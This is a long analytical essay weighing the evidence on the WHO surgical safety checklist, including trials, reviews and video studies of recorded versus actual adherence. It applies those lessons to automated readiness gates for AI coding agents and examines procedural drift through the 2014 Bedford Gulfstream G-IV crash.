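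Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. If a study can reach significance only when deaths fall by at least half, every significant result it produces will show a drop at least that large, even if the true effect is much smaller and the rest is chance. The exaggeration is made worse because journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a readiness gate for agents. If one session in 1,000 causes harm and a gate halves that rate, a company would need about 47,000 sessions with the gate and another 47,000 without it to detect the difference. At 10,000 sessions a year, that would take more than nine years.

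### Randomised trials in Norway and India

Random assignment is the usual way to separate the effect of a treatment from everything else that changes. It is difficult with a checklist, because a surgical team that has learned to introduce itself and discuss the risks can't unlearn this for patients assigned to surgery without the list. Hospitals may also refuse to go without a list they believe saves lives.

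A stepped-wedge trial avoids both problems. All groups start without the checklist, then adopt it one at a time, at regular intervals and in random order, until every group has it. No group stops using the checklist after adopting it.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used this design in two Norwegian hospitals over ten months in 2009 and 2010. The groups were five surgical specialties. After three months without the checklist, they adopted it three to four weeks apart.

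| Specialty | First 3 months | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic | no list | list | list | list | list | list |
| Cardiothoracic (heart and chest) | no list | no list | list | list | list | list |
| Neurosurgery | no list | no list | no list | list | list | list |
| General | no list | no list | no list | no list | list | list |
| Urologic | no list | no list | no list | no list | no list | list |

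Each row compares one specialty before and after it started using the list, and each column compares specialties with and without the list in the same weeks. If complications were falling everywhere for some other reason, they should also fall in the "no list" cells. The designs of the eight-hospital study and the Ontario study did not allow this check.

Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and the average hospital stay fell from 7.8 to 7.0 days. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but chance would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time. Deaths hardly changed in the larger of the two hospitals, going from 1.4% to 1.3%. In the smaller one they fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, which was statistically significant but amounts to roughly a dozen deaths before and one after.

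de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of checklist studies, object that the trial left out operations in which staff didn't follow the checklist. Staff carried out all three parts of the list in only 2,263 of the 3,083 operations after its introduction, and the 11.5% figure covers only those. If staff tend to skip the list when a patient is in serious trouble, this removes some of the sickest patients from one side of the comparison.

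The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain most of the result. Haugen and colleagues also report a complication rate of 12.4% across all 3,083 operations, which makes the reduction 38% instead of 42%. By subtraction, the rate was about 15% in the 820 operations where staff didn't complete the whole list. That is higher than the 11.5% with a completed list, which fits the objection, but still well below the 19.9% without the list. Either a partly completed list also helped, or something other than the list was reducing complications.

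The mix of patients could explain some of the drop in complications. Orthopaedic surgery adopted the list first and used it longest, so its share of operations rose from 33% without the list to 55% with it. Orthopaedic patients tend to have fewer complications than most, so this shift would lower the overall rate even if the list had no effect. The shift probably made only a small difference, because the share of heart and chest operations, by far the riskiest, barely changed. After adjustment for specialty, age, health and urgency, the odds of a complication were still about half as high with the list. However, this analysis again used only the operations that followed the whole list.

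Another weakness is that the lottery set the order of only five specialties. A new surgeon or an outbreak of infection can affect hundreds of patients in one department, but the analysis treated operations as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published intervals suggest. This is still the best evidence that the checklist can reduce complications in a wealthy country.

The trial in India used a simpler design. Chaudhary, Varma and colleagues randomly assigned 700 patients at one hospital to surgery with or without a modified WHO list, 350 in each group (*Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist and Postoperative Outcomes*, 2015). De Jager and colleagues report that 35 patients (10%) died without the list and 20 (5.7%) died with it. The patients were having digestive surgery, and their risk of death was far higher than that of the patients in Ontario.

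The difference in deaths is only just statistically significant, and would have missed the usual threshold if 33 patients in the control group had died instead of 35. The review gives the probability of such a result by chance as 0.004, but the trial's abstract gives 0.04, which fits the numbers of deaths.

The share of patients with any complication fell from 52% to 46%, which wasn't statistically significant. De Jager and colleagues find it odd that deaths fell so much more than complications. This may be partly because severe complications fell more, from 0.33 to 0.23 per patient, and partly due to chance.

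The staff in the Indian trial knew which patients had the checklist, which could have biased the results in either direction. Teams may have carried good habits over to the control patients, which would hide some of the benefit, or taken extra care with the checklist group, which would exaggerate it. Knowing a patient's group can also affect how a doctor records a minor complication, but it is unlikely to affect how they record a death.

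### Adding checks before and after the operating theatre

The WHO list covers only the patient's time in the operating theatre. A longer Dutch system, the Surgical Patient Safety System (SURPASS), adds checklists for individual staff before and after surgery, such as when a patient leaves the ward or goes home.

*Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* (Storesund, Haugen and colleagues, 2020) tested these extra lists in three departments of a Norwegian hospital that already used the WHO list. The departments adopted the extra lists in steps, but not in random order. The study covered 9,009 operations between 2012 and 2015.

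Complications rose from 14.7% to 16.5% after the checklists were introduced. But after adjusting for patient type and changes over time, the researchers estimated that the checklists had reduced the odds of a complication by 27% (interval 2% to 46%).

There were good reasons to adjust the results, although a benefit that appears only after adjustment calls for caution. Neurosurgery grew from 16% of the operations to 37%, while gynaecology shrank from 37% to 12%. Complications were also rising in comparison departments and hospitals that didn't use the extra lists. The researchers suspect that Norwegian hospitals had begun to record complications more thoroughly because this affected their payments. If so, the raw increase is weak evidence that patients were doing worse. But the estimated benefit then depends on how well a statistical model separates the effect of the checklists from that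 of better record-keeping, and the interval around the estimate comes close to including no effect.

The in-hospital death rate within 30 days was 0.7% before the checklist and 0.6% after. The researchers had planned the study to detect a fall from 1.5% to 0.8%, which requires 3,641 patients in each group. Their patients were at much lower risk than expected, so the study was too small to detect a similar proportional fall.

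### What the reviews add

de Jager and colleagues collected 25 studies of the WHO list published up to June 2015. Only two were randomised, and only four had a control group over the same period. Many hospitals had introduced team training along with the checklist, which makes it hard to credit either one. The reviewers refused to combine the results into one average, because they thought that pooling such different and often weak studies would mislead.

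In studies of surgical checklists, complications fell significantly in 10 of 20 and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one.

| | Fewer complications | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 5 of 14 studies | 0 of 13 studies |
| Poorer countries | 5 of 6 studies | 3 of 4 studies |

Counting significant results is a crude method because it treats a study too small to detect an effect as evidence of no effect. This limits what we can conclude from the large gap the table appears to show between richer and poorer countries. The results for deaths are also less reliable than they appear.

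One of the three successes in poorer countries is an Indian study of 152 patients, in which one patient died before the checklist was introduced and none died afterwards. The review lists this as significant, but a single death can't support that conclusion. Another success comes from the eight-hospital study, where the reviewers seem to have confused the hospitals. They place hospital 1, where deaths fell significantly, in Jordan. The original paper places hospitals 1 to 4 in high-income countries, so hospital 1 must be in Seattle, Toronto, London or Auckland.

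The zero for richer countries also obscures the result of a Dutch study of 25,513 adults. Deaths fell from 3.13% to 2.85%. The fall wasn't significant in the unadjusted data, but it was after adjustment for differences between the patients, with an odds ratio of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.98).

It still seems likely that the checklist helps more where care is worse to begin with. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell more in the poorer countries, both in absolute terms and as a proportion. But complications also fell by about a third in that study's richer countries, and by more than that in Norway.

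*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses, each of which combines the estimates of several studies into one. All three found fewer deaths with the checklist (ratios between 0.75 and 0.77) and fewer complications (ratios between 0.56 and 0.73).

González Mariño rated confidence in all three reviews as "critically low" on AMSTAR 2, a standard tool for judging how well a review was done. The main faults were in how the reviewers combined the studies and handled publication bias. The pooled figures could still be right, but they deserve little more trust than the studies behind them. Those studies were mostly observational, and in one of the meta-analyses their results differed far more than chance would explain. Even if the pooled figures are right, deaths fall by about a quarter, not a half.

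### Newer trials

New trials of the WHO surgical checklist are hard to run because so many hospitals already use it. The randomised evidence published in 2026 is about related questions.

Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, pooled three trials of a similar WHO list for births, in India, Indonesia and Pakistan. The trials randomly assigned whole health facilities and covered 169,511 births. Staff in facilities with the list carried out 3.6 more of 15 recommended practices, such as taking the mother's blood pressure. Deaths of babies didn't differ in the full sample. In months when observers were present to record these practices, facilities with the list had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births, though the interval was wide (1.1 to 18.5). The list clearly changed what staff did while they were observed,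 but the evidence that it saved lives is much weaker, even with a sample far larger than in most surgical studies.

Phelan, Agbeko and Aregawi (2026), in *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries*, reviewed 18 randomised trials with 95,521 patients. Deaths fell significantly in four trials, none of which tested a surgical checklist. Two tested techniques in brain surgery, one tested better management of patients' blood, and one combined reviews of mothers' deaths with better care after caesareans.

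SurgPASS, a checklist for emergency abdominal surgery, is at an earlier stage of testing. According to MedPath's *Reducing Deaths After Surgery in Low- and Middle-income Countries*, its pilot trial aims to find out whether hospitals can deliver the checklist properly and how large a full trial would have to be. A good result would therefore not show that the checklist prevents deaths.

### How large is the effect?

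The main studies of the WHO checklist are easier to reconcile on deaths than their headlines suggest. The table shows the risk or odds of death with the checklist divided by the risk or odds without it. The first three intervals are approximate, calculated from the published death rates on the assumption that all patients were independent. The last two results are published adjusted odds ratios.

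| Study | Patients or operations | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, India | 700 | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.97 |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 3,811 | 0.63 | 0.35 to 1.10 |
| *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, eight countries | 7,688 | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.83 |
| Dutch study in the review by de Jager and colleagues | 25,513 | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.98 |
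| *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* | 215,711 | 0.91 | 0.80 to 1.03 |

All five intervals include a reduction of a little under a fifth. The famous halving was always a rough estimate, and the two largest studies showed much smaller effects. This pattern would be expected if the true benefit is modest and small studies get attention when chance inflates their results. The effect may also differ between settings, so a trial in very sick patients in India may be a poor guide to the effect at a hospital in Toronto.

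In hospitals in wealthy countries, the evidence suggests that surgical checklists reduce deaths by between zero and about a fifth. The benefit may well be larger in poorer countries, but those estimates are based on few deaths and weakly designed studies. There is little sign that checklists do harm. In an Israeli study of 760 patients, deaths rose from 0.8% to 2.7%, but this was only a few deaths, and the researchers didn't adjust for differences between the groups.

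The results for complications are harder to reconcile. Complications fell by more than a third in the eight hospitals and in Norway, where the numbers were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. In Ontario the odds ratio was 0.97, and its confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 10%. No single effect size fits all of these results, so either a real improvement went unrecorded in Ontario, or the checklist worked much better in some hospitals than in others.

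## Why did the same checklist work in some hospitals and not in others?

The Ontario study started a dispute that is still unsettled. Supporters of the checklist blamed how hospitals had used it, while the Ontario researchers thought the earlier results were implausibly good.

### The explanations

Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and Harvard health-policy professor who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, thought that Ontario's hospitals had recorded the checklist without carrying it out. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his argument that ticking boxes does not reduce complications unless staff do what the list calls for. When a list is compulsory, whoever keeps the record will tick every box, so nobody knows how often staff carry out the checks unless someone watches. Leape also doubted that even full use would show an effect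 within three months, according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the WHO list, put more weight on the government's order. Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, objects that hospitals got a mandate without team training, local adaptation of the list or any tracking of whether staff took it up. Scotland spent several years on its programme, with a local champion at every hospital, and death rates that had been flat began to fall. (Scotland had no comparison group either.)

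The successes could also be due mostly to training rather than to the list. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* points out that the only studies to match the eight-hospital result had added team training or a wider safety system. Gawande cites a programme in 74 US veterans' hospitals that combined the list with a day of team training. Deaths fell by 18% compared with controls, but that result supports the training as much as the list. Leape might not see this as an objection to the checklist. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he describes it as a way to build a team, in which the surgeon explains the plan and everyone gives their name so that each person feels responsible.

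Another possibility is that good hospitals had little left to gain. According to PSNet's summary of the Ontario study, patients there were doing about as well before the checklist as patients in earlier studies did after it.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, suspect that the checklist's true effect is small. They note that critics offered many reasons for the lack of benefit, but few considered that the list might not work. They argue that all the items on the list combined would not halve deaths, and that earlier research estimated that perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. North American hospitals had also been marking the surgical site, confirming the patient's identity and monitoring oxygen for years before they adopted the list.

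Timing is a weak explanation for Ontario's results. The study there measured outcomes from the fourth to the sixth month after each hospital adopted the list. Deaths in the veterans' hospitals began to fall after three months, so a similar effect should have started to appear in Ontario during that period. Longer and shorter study periods gave similar results.

The data are less informative about training and adaptation. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 reported a special intervention or educational programme, which seems to contradict Gawande. But *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) recounts an objection from critics of the study that hospitals had only handed out educational material. Only nine hospitals were known to have written their own version of the list. The effect didn't vary much with the version used, but nine hospitals are too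 few for a good test. Hospitals that adopted the list before the mandate did no better than those that adopted it later. The researchers took early adoption as a sign of enthusiasm, but it is only a rough indicator of what staff felt.

### Recorded and observed use

Leape's explanation depends on adherence, meaning how fully staff carry out a checklist as intended, not how often they record it as done. Nearly all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%, and the lowest reported 91.6%. The checklist coordinator usually decided whether each operation counted as compliant. The figures also come from the first half of 2013, more than two years after the last hospital in the study adopted the checklist. They therefore show almost nothing about what teams did during the months the researchers compared.

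Møller and colleagues compared checklist records with video of 45 operations in one gynaecological operating room in Copenhagen. The hospital had adapted the WHO checklist to 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. In the records, 89% of items were marked as done, but the researchers counted only 47% on video.

| Item | Recorded as done | Observed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and procedure confirmed at timeout | 100% | 100% |
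| Surgeon's expected critical events | 91% | 69% |
| Anaesthetist's expected critical events | 89% | 22% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Instrument, needle and sponge count at sign out | 100% | 42% |
| Equipment problems at sign out | 95% | 8% |

(The last two rows cover only operations that had a sign out, which was 42 in the records and 36 on video.)

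The 47% understates how many safety steps the teams completed, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthesia machine, for example, but rarely told anyone, and other people in the room can't act on a check they don't hear about. Staff had also counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early for the count to qualify.

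At least six of the recorded sign outs didn't take place when they should have. Less often, records omitted checks that had been done. Every team confirmed the patient's identity at sign in, but six records left it out. In 31 of the operations, the nurse had ticked most sign-in items for every patient, including blood loss and antibiotics, which teams hardly ever discussed. Such ticks are rubber stamps, meaning checks recorded as passed although nobody examined the item, or at best ticks for work the nurse assumed someone else had done.

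A single room is a small sample, but a larger Belgian study found almost the same gap. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues filmed 212 operations on blood vessels for *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (2026). Teams reported completing 95.5% of timeout items, but observers saw them complete 46.8%. The patient's name was almost the only item on which the reports and observations agreed. Experienced surgeons were less likely both to start the timeout and to finish it. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the study, adds that teams covered fewer items with an electronic list than with a paper one, although they communicated about equally well with both.

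*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found the same pattern without cameras. In an earlier survey, more than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that responded had said they used the state's version of the checklist. For the study, staff at ten hospitals discreetly observed 854 operations. Before the incision, teams confirmed the patient and procedure in at least 95% of operations, but they introduced themselves in 30%, discussed expected blood loss in 19% and discussed the length of the operation in 16%. Three hospitals carried out the checks before anaesthesia in 5% of operations or fewer. Observers reported that doctors participated actively in only 71% of cases.

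Some omissions were probably harmless. Biffl and colleagues point out that people who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves, and that blood loss may not be worth discussing before a short, routine operation. The observers didn't record how complex each case was, so nobody can tell how many omissions mattered.

In both Copenhagen and Colorado, teams were best at confirming the patient and the procedure, which hospitals had required long before the WHO list. They were worst at introductions and at discussing risks, which were new to many of them. This supports both Leape and Urbach. If Ontario's teams behaved the same way, they skipped many of the checks that could have made a difference while completing those that changed little.

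### Can poor use account for the Ontario result?

If the checklist prevents deaths only when a team uses it in full, the overall fall in deaths is the effect of full use multiplied by the share of operations that get it. If full use cuts deaths by 47%, the fall in the eight-hospital study, then Ontario's fall of about 9% implies full use in roughly a fifth of operations. That share is plausible, because *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found that 93% of patients had a checklist form in their chart but only 22% of the lists were complete.

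The same calculation applies to the eight hospitals, though, where Gawande says adoption was also "far from perfect". If two-thirds of those patients got the full list, it would have to prevent about 70% of deaths among them to produce an overall fall of 47%. That would make Urbach and colleagues' point about how many deaths are avoidable very hard to answer.

An effect smaller than halving deaths is easier to believe. If full use of the checklist prevents 20% of deaths and just under half of Ontario's patients received it, deaths would fall by 9%. Poor use can explain why Ontario's benefit was small, but it can't reconcile that result with the claim that the checklist halves deaths. Nobody observed Ontario's operating rooms during the study, so the share of operations with full use is a guess.

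### What changed in Norway

If the checklist works, it should change how staff care for patients, and those changes should lead to fewer complications. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) looked for both effects in data from the Norwegian trial. They analysed 3,702 operations in three specialties at the larger hospital, which already recorded antibiotics and measures to keep patients warm.

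Both kinds of care could plausibly reduce complications. Antibiotics protect best if they are in the tissue before the surgeon cuts. Even mild cooling during surgery raises the risk of wound infection, makes blood transfusions more likely, and strains the heart. The Norwegian version of the checklist includes questions about warmth at both sign in and timeout.

| | Without the list (1,398 operations) | All three parts used (1,743) | List introduced but not used (256) |
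|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics before the incision | 54.5% | 68.5% | 46.1% |
| Antibiotics only after the incision | 12.5% | 8.2% | 33.2% |
| Warm-air blanket | 35.3% | 46.8% | 22.7% |
| Warmed intravenous fluids | 54.8% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| Infection | 7.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Respiratory complication | 8.3% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| Heart complication | 8.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Blood transfusion during surgery | 6.8% | 4.5% | 7.4% |

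When teams used all three parts of the checklist, patients got more of the recommended care and had fewer complications of every kind in the table. Haugen and colleagues conclude that it improved care, which in turn improved outcomes.

The first half of that conclusion is fairly convincing, because the differences in antibiotics and warming remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of surgery, its urgency and the anaesthetic. But the apparent improvement in site marking across all operations disappeared after adjustment.

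The second half is weaker, because the changes in care were too small to explain the results. After the list arrived, the share of all patients who got antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%. Patients who got them had about half the odds of infection (an odds ratio of 0.54), so a rise of nine percentage points should cut infections by about 5%. The warm-air blankets were more strongly associated with fewer infections (0.24), but both changes together should cut infections by only about 12%. Infections fell by half, from 7.4% to 3.6%. Even after the researchers adjusted for the measured care, patient differences and time, the odds of infection with the list were 0.52 times the odds without it.

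Infections were also rare in the 256 operations where teams didn't use the list after its introduction. The infection rate was 3.9%, even though a third of these patients got antibiotics only after the incision. That is only ten infections, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 7%. Still, infections may have been falling for some other reason. Respiratory complications fit the researchers' account much better, since they stayed near their old level when teams didn't use the list.

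The checklist's team briefing and most of its risk assessments may have contributed to the results, but Haugen and colleagues had no data on them. Staff in the Norwegian hospitals also had an unusual amount of help. Researchers gave advice in operating rooms, met with the teams after two weeks and two months, and put up posters with compliance rates. By most accounts, Ontario's hospitals had nothing comparable. But every group in the Norwegian trial got this support along with the checklist, so the trial can't separate their effects.

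The way use was measured is also a problem. Nurses recorded on paper and electronically whether their teams had carried out each part. When the two records disagreed, the researchers used the electronic one. The Danish video suggests that such records can greatly overstate what teams did. The advisers in the Norwegian operating rooms may have made the records more accurate, but "all three parts used" still means that a nurse recorded them as used.

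### Better checklists or better teams?

A team that finishes the checklist may also differ in other ways from one that doesn't. Its surgeon may listen more, its members may know one another, and its patient may be less urgently ill. Any of these could improve results even if the checklist had no effect. In a study that PSNet summarises, trained observers found that teams with better communication and leadership completed more of the checklist. The observers saw teams use it as intended in only 3% of operations.

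Comparing death rates by how much of the checklist teams completed can be misleading, as a Dutch study of 25,513 adults shows. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* groups results this way. When the list was complete, the odds of death were 0.44 times what they had been before the list was introduced. When it was incomplete, they were 1.09 times as high, which is no improvement. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a team that leaves out one item loses the whole benefit.

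Urbach and colleagues offer a more believable explanation, which is that staff in that study most often skipped the checklist when patients were at high risk, such as in emergencies, so the patients with completed checklists would mostly have survived anyway. The study's overall odds ratio of 0.85 is a much better guide because it counts every patient. Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues (2015) recommend full over partial completion in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, based on English data, but their comparison has the same problem.

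One way to reduce the problem is to change how teams use the list and see whether results change. Etheridge and colleagues did this at two academic hospitals where the existing checklist was underperforming. According to PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist*, they redesigned and reintroduced the list, after which staff completed more items and used it more as intended. Physician's Weekly reports that the researchers observed 161 operations before the change and 91 at the end. The average teamwork score rose from 37.1 to 42.4 points, and interruptions caused by equipment fell by 87%, though the uncertainty interval runs from 22% to 98%.

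These results make it likely that hospitals can revive a neglected checklist, at least for a while, but they don't establish that patients benefit. Deaths and serious complications also fell, but the researchers treated those analyses as exploratory, and a before-and-after comparison has the same weakness here as in the eight-hospital study. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some hospitals to get a redesigned list and training while the others keep their old list, and then observe what teams do in both groups.

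Until someone runs such a trial, the most plausible explanation is that the checklist has a modest effect, that careless use reduces it further, and that some of the larger improvements came from training or from changes unrelated to the list. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* surveyed staff in China, who scored 76% on a test about the timeout but carried it out only 45% of the time. Better instruction would not have closed that gap, but a less rigid hierarchy or a less hurried shift might have.

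### Which lessons apply to automated gates

Software removes the most common fault in these studies, which is skipped checks. A script that checks the branch, the uncommitted work and the build tool runs every check each time, regardless of the hour or whether someone is waiting. It can also log each check as it runs, so nobody has to tick a box for work that a colleague may not have done.

A gate that relies on someone's word has the same problem as the hospital checklists. If an engineer only has to tick a box marked "backup restorable", the Copenhagen records give a fair indication of how reliable that tick may be. A script can also record a pass without doing the check, for example by logging "backup: passed" whenever it finds a backup file, without testing whether the file can be restored. A 99% pass rate is no more reassuring here than it was in Ontario. Somebody has to compare a sample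 of passes with the real state of the system.

Staff in Copenhagen counted the sponges accurately, as far as anyone knows, but they counted early, and surgeons could still use sponges afterward. A script that checks for uncommitted work at six in the evening has the same weakness if the agent starts at eleven, because someone could change files in between.

Companies should also expect the pattern that distorted the Dutch results. An engineer is most likely to bypass a gate during an outage, when the agent may be working on live systems under time pressure. Sessions that went through the gate will have fewer accidents than sessions that didn't, even if the gate is useless. To judge the gate fairly, a company has to count all sessions after it introduced the gate, including the bypassed ones.

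Urbach's objection about standard practice also applies here. If the coding tool already won't start without a valid login, a login check in the gate prevents nothing. The credentials search and the test restore are more likely to be worth the effort, because most teams weren't doing them before.

Local adaptation matters for a different reason in software. Surgical teams can skip an item that doesn't suit the operation, and often do, but a script applies an unsuitable check every time and stops work needlessly until someone fixes or disables the check.

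Automated checks don't reproduce any of the conversation that a surgical checklist prompts. When a surgeon warns of heavy bleeding, the anaesthetist can order blood, and a nurse who hears the plan may notice that an instrument is missing. An automated check passes no information between people, so on the overnight run all six checks can pass while a colleague at home is planning to edit the same files before breakfast.

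It is unclear how much this loss matters. In the Norwegian data, antibiotics and warming explain less than half of the fall in infections, so talking may have helped, but Haugen and colleagues couldn't measure the briefings. In Copenhagen and Colorado, teams skipped much of the conversation anyway. A company that wants this benefit has to arrange the conversation separately from the gate. Before going home, the engineer could tell the rest of the team which files the agent will change and ask whether anyone else needs them that night. This takes a minute but works only if somebody answers.

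## How does skipping a check become normal?

Hospitals rarely know when a team stopped doing a check or whether harm followed, but aircraft recorders can show both. After a business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2014, investigators could look up whether its pilots had tested their controls before each of 176 takeoffs.

### The Bedford accident

On the night of 31 May 2014, two pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers boarded a Gulfstream G-IV for a flight home to Atlantic City. This account of what followed draws on *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

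A gust lock holds a parked G-IV's elevator, ailerons and rudder still so that wind can't damage them. The pilots should release it before they start the engines. Afterwards, one of them should move every control from stop to stop, which would reveal a lock that was still on. This crew skipped both steps, and the cockpit recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the eleven minutes between boarding and reaching the runway.

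As the jet turned onto the runway, the message "RUDDER LIMIT" appeared in blue letters. The locked rudder had triggered it, but the flight manual classed the message as advisory and required no action. The pilots discussed it briefly and began the takeoff.

| Seconds after brake release | Speed (knots) | Runway left (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6,811 | The flying pilot pushes the throttles forward, but they stop well short of the usual setting |
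| 9 | 44 | 6,442 | A pilot engages the autothrottle, which pushes them further |
| 13 | 65 | 6,113 | The flying pilot remarks that the throttles wouldn't go further by hand |
| 25 | 125 | 4,112 | The other pilot calls for the nose to come up |
| 26 | 129 | 3,898 | The flying pilot says "lock is on" for the first of seven times |
| 32 | 150 | 2,532 | One pilot cuts hydraulic power to the controls |
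| 36 | 162 | 1,373 | Braking begins |
| 40 | 156 | 326 | A pilot pulls the throttles back |
| 41 | 151 | 0 | The jet leaves the runway |

The crew missed another warning between 60 and 80 knots, when the airflow should have moved the control column back from its forward position but didn't. The manual mentions this check in a note, but the short cockpit checklist omitted it.

The other pilot never answered the remarks about the lock. An abort done correctly would have kept the jet on the pavement if the crew had begun it within about 11 seconds of the first remark. Cutting the hydraulics was probably an attempt to free the lock. Some G-IV pilots knew this as a way to release a jammed lock on the ground without shutting down the engines. But at 150 knots, the air pressure on the elevator meant that moving the handle would have taken about 189 pounds of force.

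The jet ran through a fence into a ravine and caught fire. The impact was survivable, but all seven people aboard died. A locked elevator had also caused the Model 299 to crash in 1935.

### The interlock that allowed too much throttle

The G-IV had an interlock that should have prevented the attempt. With the gust lock on, the throttle levers were supposed to move no more than about 6 degrees out of 58, which is too little for any significant acceleration. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the levers moved between 18 and 24 degrees.

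At Bedford the levers moved even further after the pilot engaged the autothrottle, probably because a pin in the lock handle broke. But the interlock would have failed even with the pin intact. The NTSB calculated that the jet would still have reached takeoff speed, about seven seconds later and 1,200 feet farther along the runway.

Gulfstream had based the interlock on earlier models but changed its geometry. To certify it, the company reviewed three engineering drawings, and the Federal Aviation Administration accepted that review as proof. Gulfstream didn't test the interlock on a G-IV, and the regulator didn't ask it to. Pilots who used the throttles to check whether the lock was on were therefore relying on a design that had been checked only in drawings.

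### One crew or many?

The same two pilots had flown all of the jet's previous 175 recorded takeoffs, over nine months. They made a complete control check before two of them and a partial one before 16. Before the other 157, they moved none of the controls through its full range. The NTSB reports that they skipped the complete check before 98% of the takeoffs.

The pilots didn't skip the check out of ignorance. Both had passed a refresher course in September 2013, and a contract pilot who had flown with one of them several years earlier recalled that his colleague did a complete control check before every flight, from memory rather than by reading out a list. That colleague seems to have stopped doing the check at some point afterwards.

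Nobody else was in a good position to notice. The flight department had passed two voluntary safety audits, but the second auditor praised its practices without seeing a flight, because none was scheduled during the visit. One of the two pilots was also the person responsible for making pilots follow procedures. The two flew almost exclusively with each other, so neither had to explain the missing check to a new colleague. The NTSB notes that pilots at a large airline keep flying with new partners, which makes it harder for a crew to develop its own habits.

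Airline crews also deviate from procedure. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, 49% of which involved at least one intentional deviation. It had no such figures for control checks in business aviation, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), the industry's trade group, to collect them.

The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did not make a full, valid check before more than one flight in six. They made only a partial check before 15.62% of flights and no valid check of any control before 2.03%.

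*Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports this and states in its subtitle that nearly a fifth of business pilots "habitually neglected" the check. The data count flights, not pilots, so they can't support that claim. A fifth of crews might always cut the check short, or most crews might do so occasionally. Some partial checks may also reflect unclear instructions, since the NBAA team found that descriptions of the check vary between manufacturers.

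The Bedford crew was still unusual. Crews who failed to move any control fully before 90% of their flights could have flown at most about 2.3% of the flights in the study, because the overall rate of missing checks was no more than about 2%. But the study may understate the problem in business aviation as a whole, because only about 1% of operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those operators probably have more careful pilots.

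News of the accident seems to have changed behaviour for a while. Before the accident, crews made no check on an average of 2.80% of flights. After the accident and a preliminary report two weeks later, the average fell to 1.47%, with a low of 0.91% in October 2014. Without January 2013, a very bad month, the earlier average would still be about 2.6%, assuming the months had similar numbers of flights.

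By December 2015, three months after the final report, the rate was back at 2.03%. That figure covers one month and perhaps 80 such flights, so a few crews could account for much of the rise. The rate of partial checks never changed significantly. The seven deaths apparently led some crews to do at least part of the check, but there is little sign that any crews began finishing it as a result.

### Why skipping looks safe

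William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, said that crews who go a long time without finding a problem in routine checks "may begin to regard such checks as less important" (AVweb's report on the NTSB findings). The NTSB calls the result procedural drift, a growing gap between the written procedure and what people do. Every skip that ends well then makes the problem worse, because it looks like further evidence that the check was unnecessary.

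The overnight agent's credentials check shows how weak that evidence is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of sessions have a hazard and one hazardous session in 100 causes harm. An engineer who always skips the check will then cause harm in one session in 10,000 on average. At 250 sessions a year, the probability of a whole year without harm is

0.9999²⁵⁰ ≈ 97.5%

On average, the engineer would wait 40 years for the first accident, saving a little time in every session until then.

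A year of uneventful sessions is almost no evidence that the check is useless, though it feels like a lot of experience. Suppose the engineer begins by thinking it equally likely that skipping the check never causes harm and that it causes harm once in 10,000 sessions. A year without harm is certain in the first case and 97.5% likely in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the check is useless rises only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.975), or 50.6%.

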